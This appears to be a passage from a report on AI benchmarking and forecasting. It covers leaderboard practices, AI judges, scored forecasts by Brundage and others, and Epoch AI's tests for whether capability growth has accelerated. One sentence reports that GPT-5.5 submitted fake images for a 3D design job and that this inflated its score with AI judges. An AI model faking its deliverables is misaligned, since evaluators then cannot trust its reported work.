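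Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently and to cap private testing, perhaps at three versions per company at a time. These changes would cost little money, but companies might submit fewer unfinished models if they couldn't withdraw a bad result.

Independent runs prevent companies from choosing which scores to report, but the tester still has to choose a set-up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results for one model on a test in which agents have to work out unfamiliar surroundings. The model scored 62.7% for $26,000 with a standard set-up that let it keep notes, and 99.9% for $19,000 with one that preserved its earlier reasoning and used a lower reasoning setting. Switching set-ups partway through a series could therefore add a 37-point jump. Keeping the old one makes the series consistent but may underrate models that work better with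 the new one.

Human judges are better than automatic ones at assessing a whole piece of work, but they are expensive. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing them with AI judges that it had calibrated on older models. 新智元 reports that the AI judges ranked the models in roughly the right order but overrated GPT-5.5 by a factor of almost 3 and Opus 4.8 by about 2.5. GPT-5.5 had submitted fake images for one 3D design job, and a judge could detect this only by opening the design itself. Judges that are accurate for old models but too generous to new ones distort the trend as well as individual scores, so relying on them would have made progress look much faster than it was.

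Reviews of benchmarks can catch faulty questions and misleading scores. In October 2026, Epoch AI published verdicts on four benchmarks, passing one and finding three flawed. Another four lacked enough published information for a verdict.

Measuring consistency multiplies the cost of testing, because each model has to repeat every task. Repeating short questions about coffee mugs is affordable, but four attempts at each of the 240 freelance projects, at Fable 5's limit of $150 per attempt, could cost $144,000 for one model, not including pay for anyone who judges the results.

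## How well past trends predict, and whether progress has sped up

The simplest way to forecast AI performance is to extend a trend line. A few people have published such forecasts with dates and probabilities and later checked them. Their results give a rough idea of how far to trust a trend a year or so ahead. The trend may also have become steeper since 2024, which would make older trend lines a poor guide.

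### Brundage's Atari curves and 2017 forecasts

In April 2016 Brundage plotted the best mean and median human-normalised scores across several dozen Atari games, and extended each series with a straight line and an exponential curve. In May he predicted that the best median score would be between 190% and 250% by the end of the year, assuming it would fall between the linear and exponential projections.

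Two DeepMind papers then reported medians near the bottom and the top of that range, and in January 2017 Brundage judged the forecast about right. But a year later, in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) put the best median of 2016 at about 150% for systems that used the same settings for every game, and at about 250% for systems tuned to each game. By the first standard, which he used for his 2017 forecasts, the 2016 range was too high.

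For 2017 he gave each forecast a confidence level, which makes it possible to score them:

| Forecast for the end of 2017 | Confidence | Came true? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best median Atari score of 300–500% | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Best median Atari score of 400–500% | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Best mean Atari score of 1,500–4,000% | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| A program matches an older one on Atari with 5% of the data | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
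| Over 120% of human level in Labyrinth, another DeepMind test | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| No person beats AlphaGo in a five-game match | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| No human-level AI | 95% | Yes | 0.0025 |
| Over 120% of human level at *Montezuma's Revenge* | 70% | No | 0.49 |
| A really impressive result in transfer learning | 70% | No | 0.49 |
| Better than people on most speech benchmarks | 60% | No | 0.36 |
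| A top-three program in the yearly StarCraft contest uses deep learning | 60% | No | 0.36 |

The Brier score is the average of the squared errors:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. An 80% forecast adds 0.04 to the sum if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so a confident forecast that turns out wrong makes the score much worse.

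Brundage calculated a score of 0.22, which he called slightly better than chance. He included a failed forecast about which methods would help with transfer learning, although he had said he would leave it out. Without it, the score for the eleven forecasts in the table is 0.21.

His score was close to 0.25 mainly because he was seldom very confident, so it is less damning than it sounds. Even if his confidence levels had been exactly right, with 60% forecasts coming true 60% of the time and so on, he could have expected a score of about 0.19. His forecasts implied that nearly eight of the eleven would come true, and seven did.

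Brundage's three forecasts that extended Atari curves have an average squared error of 0.12. His other eight average 0.25, no better than always saying 50%. He also concluded that he did best where he could extrapolate numbers. But both median forecasts came true because of a single system, Ape-X, which had a median score of 434% and used far more computing power than earlier systems. Among systems with resources like those of 2016, the best median was 223%. Marc Bellemare, an Atari researcher who helped with the scoring, thought all three extrapolations would have failed if computing power had been held equal. Brundage's overall score would then have been 0.30, worse than always saying 50%. The curves predicted the published record well partly because researchers began using much more computing power.

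All four failed forecasts overestimated progress. On speech and *Montezuma's Revenge*, Brundage relied too much on a few optimistic experts, and on transfer learning he mistook excitement about the subject for a sign of imminent results. Some of his forecasts could fail only by overestimating progress, since "over 120%" has no upper limit.

### Forecasts on mathematics and knowledge tests

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The two most closely watched benchmarks were MMLU and MATH. MATH is a set of contest problems, and the best accuracy on it was then 6.9%.

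The forecasters expected a score of 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the best model scored 67.5%. Their forecasts were only slightly too low for video recognition, and too high for recognising images altered to fool the system.

The record MATH score came from a paper published on 30 June, the last day that counted for the forecasts. If the paper had appeared a day later, the forecasters would have seemed too optimistic. But they hadn't expected a score above 50% until 2025, so their forecast was about three years too late either way.

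By June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt (2023) compared several groups of forecasters in *AI Forecasting*. Steinhardt's own forecasts from July 2022 did well, with the MATH result at the 41st percentile of the predicted range and the MMLU result at the 66th. Metaculus, a website that pools many people's forecasts, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but were again far too low on MMLU. Their July 2022 median was 72.5%, below the 74.2% that Steinhardt estimated two existing models could already achieve in combination.

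A larger tournament in 2022 also produced forecasts that were too low. It included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting other kinds of event. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to the progress that later occurred on four AI benchmarks, and the superforecasters 9.7%. For a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%. The experts were clearly closer, although an unlikely event can happen without the forecast being wrong, and the four benchmark results are not independent, because progress on one mathematics test makes progress on another more likely.

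### The surveys for 2025 and 2026

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers and followers to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) describes the 421 respondents, who answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. The results below are from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*:

| Measure | Figure given in the survey | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
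|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, operating a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
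| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters guessed too low on four of the five benchmarks, though only slightly on two, and 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified. They did much worse on revenue, where the true figure was almost double their median. Some respondents also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value. The true value fell inside 70–87% of these ranges for the benchmarks, but only 58% for revenue.

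The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck. OpenAI announced its model o3, with a FrontierMath score of 24%, while the survey was open. The median forecast made before the announcement was below 24%, so o3 had exceeded it before 2025 began. People who answered after the announcement tended to guess too high, and the two errors largely cancelled out in the overall median.

Poor records of existing performance explain some of the other errors. The survey gave 35% as the best score on Cybench, but a US government institute had already measured 45% for o1. The survey's starting figure for revenue included an August 2024 number for OpenAI, and Epoch AI later put the end-of-year total at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most about $19 billion from the correct starting point. The outdated figure therefore explains only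 a small part of the revenue error, which came mostly from revenue growing about 4.8-fold in one year.

Other forecasters overestimated progress in software repair by more. AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score reached 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

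AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced a second AI Digest survey, which closed on 25 January 2026. Its questions include the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and the doubling time of METR's time horizons. They resolve on 31 December, so nobody can score the forecasts yet.

Some forecasts for 2026 have already proved too low. In January Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March considered that much too conservative. METR's November results include a model that can finish tasks about a working week long. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that two of its forecasters shortened their estimates of the doubling time for horizons from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months.

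Other groups seem to have expected a slowdown. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how long the best time horizon at 80% success would be by the end of the year. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast of 3.4 hours, compared with an actual best of 1.5 hours on 20 April. That implies a doubling time of about seven months, although horizons at 50% success had been doubling in little more than four months since 2023.

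Forecasters have therefore both overestimated and underestimated progress. The largest benchmark error was on MATH, where forecasters had only a few low scores to extrapolate from before a new method raised the record from about 7% to 50%. Such jumps are the main risk in extrapolating from a new benchmark. Combining many benchmarks into one index should make jumps smaller, but progress on the index can still speed up.

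### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, looked for a speed-up since 2023 on four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from the programming test WeirdML

For each measure, Epoch AI tried to fit eight curves, listed here from the slowest implied growth to the fastest. In the equations, y is the score and t is the number of years since the first result. A program chooses the other values to fit the data.

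| Curve | Equation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | Constant progress |
| Two separate lines | One line for each group | Reasoning models and other models have their own levels and rates |
| Line with at most one bend | Chosen by the program | The rate may change once |
| Logarithmic speed-up | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Progress speeds up, but less and less |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | The rate rises steadily |
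| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | The rate rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | y = a + beᶜᵗ | The rate itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | The score becomes infinite at time t₀ |

A flexible curve can usually fit past data closely, but it may do so by following random bumps that won't recur. Epoch AI therefore judged the curves by their predictions. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured how far the predictions were from the scores of later models. It then added the next model, refitted the curves, and repeated this until the data ran out. The main test was the average error over the six months after each cutoff.

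This test gave strong evidence that progress had sped up on the ECI, time horizons and mathematics. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted best, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data don't show whether progress sped up once or is still speeding up. This matters for forecasting because the two-line model projects progress at the newer rate, while an exponential curve soon predicts much higher performance.

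Forecasting in real time would also have been harder than fitting the winning curve, because nobody could have drawn a line for reasoning models before any existed. A straight line through the earlier models would have predicted badly. Epoch AI's trend for non-reasoning models, extended from February 2025 to June 2026, reaches about 144 points on the ECI, well below Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5.

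Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, where a single straight line predicted results best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. But Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

### Two estimates of the ECI's growth

Epoch AI has published two other analyses of the index. The first found that growth rose by about 90% in April 2024. The second found that the best reasoning models gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models.

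| | Change at one date | Reasoning and other models |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | December 2021 to December 2025 | March 2023 to June 2026 |
| Record-setting models | 17 | 13 reasoning, 10 other |
| Do the two lines have to meet? | Yes | No |
| Slower rate, points a year | 8.3 | 6 |
| Faster rate, points a year | 15.5 | 14 |

The faster rates in the two analyses are similar, but the slower rates differ, partly because the data start at different points. The first analysis includes the steep climb from the language models of late 2021 to GPT-4. The second starts with GPT-4, which was well above the trend line and wasn't beaten by another model for almost a year. Starting from a high point makes the line flatter.

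The estimated date of the acceleration depends on whether the two trend lines have to meet. In the second analysis, the line for reasoning models begins in September 2024, nearly 5 points above the line for other models. In the first, Epoch AI required the lines to meet, so the steeper line had to start earlier to reach the same height. The best-fitting date was 8 April 2024, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to 19 August 2024. OpenAI released the first reasoning models on 12 September 2024, after the interval had ended. Taken literally, this would mean that reasoning models did not start the acceleration, but the date is more likely early because the lines were required to meet.

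One model's release date may also have contributed. The first analysis gives Gemini 1.5 Pro a score of 132.3 and dates it to May 2024. The data for the second analysis list a May version that scored 127.2 and a September version that scored 132.7. If the first analysis paired the September version's score with the May version's date, it would have made progress seem to speed up too early.

The two estimates of the speed-up don't conflict. The second, about 2.2 times, is well within the first's 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 times.

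### Results since the summer of 2026

The second analysis uses data from 1 September 2026. Epoch AI projects a record of about 170 points on 1 January 2027, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176. No model had beaten Claude Fable 5's June score by the time of the analysis, which left the record nearly 3 points below the trend, or about ten weeks of progress at 14 points a year. This shortfall is weak evidence of a slowdown, because gaps between records are normal and Fable 5 was slightly above the trend when it came out.

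METR's November update suggests that progress has continued to speed up. It found that time horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months, compared with 4.3 months in METR's January estimate for models since 2023. But METR also introduced much longer tasks in November, and its January revision showed that changing the tasks can make growth look faster.

### Why a change of pace is hard to establish

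The ECI covers hundreds of models, but only those that set a record affect its frontier trend. In the first analysis, just six of the 17 record-setters came out before the April 2024 break. Two of them, DeepMind's Gopher and Google's GLaM, appeared five days apart in December 2021. The index rose by about 17 points a year from Gopher to GPT-4, and by about 13 from GLaM to GPT-4. Both rates are close to the supposedly new pace after the break, so progress may have returned to its earlier speed after a quiet year following GPT-4. The 2021 scores are too uncertain to confirm this or rule it out, since Gopher's 90% interval runs from 82 to 110.

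More frequent releases can also look like faster progress, because companies then publish each improvement sooner. Epoch AI checked for this by drawing straight lines between successive records and still found an acceleration.

**The scale** also affects whether progress appears to have sped up. Changing the ECI's zero point or unit doesn't alter a ratio such as 14 to 6, but stretching the lower part of the scale more than the upper part does. For time horizons, a better scale might strengthen the case for acceleration. Between early 2023 and late 2024, the best models' horizons grew mostly within the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly more difficult, so the models' ability may have grown less than their horizons suggest.

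Even if the acceleration is real, reasoning may not be the whole cause. At about the same time, companies began using more reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results) and more computing power for each answer. Epoch AI also counts every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model, including some that don't reason at length. Its comparison is therefore partly between two periods, and it can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effects of other changes.

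The three measures that sped up also depend heavily on mathematics and programming, whose easily checked answers suit reinforcement learning. Even within software, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that time horizons are about 20 times longer on a class of easy-to-check tasks than on METR's tasks. Its author had expected them to be about four times longer. AI may have improved at a steadier pace on work that is harder to check. Epoch AI wants to test more fields, but few benchmarks can measure both 2023 models and today's.
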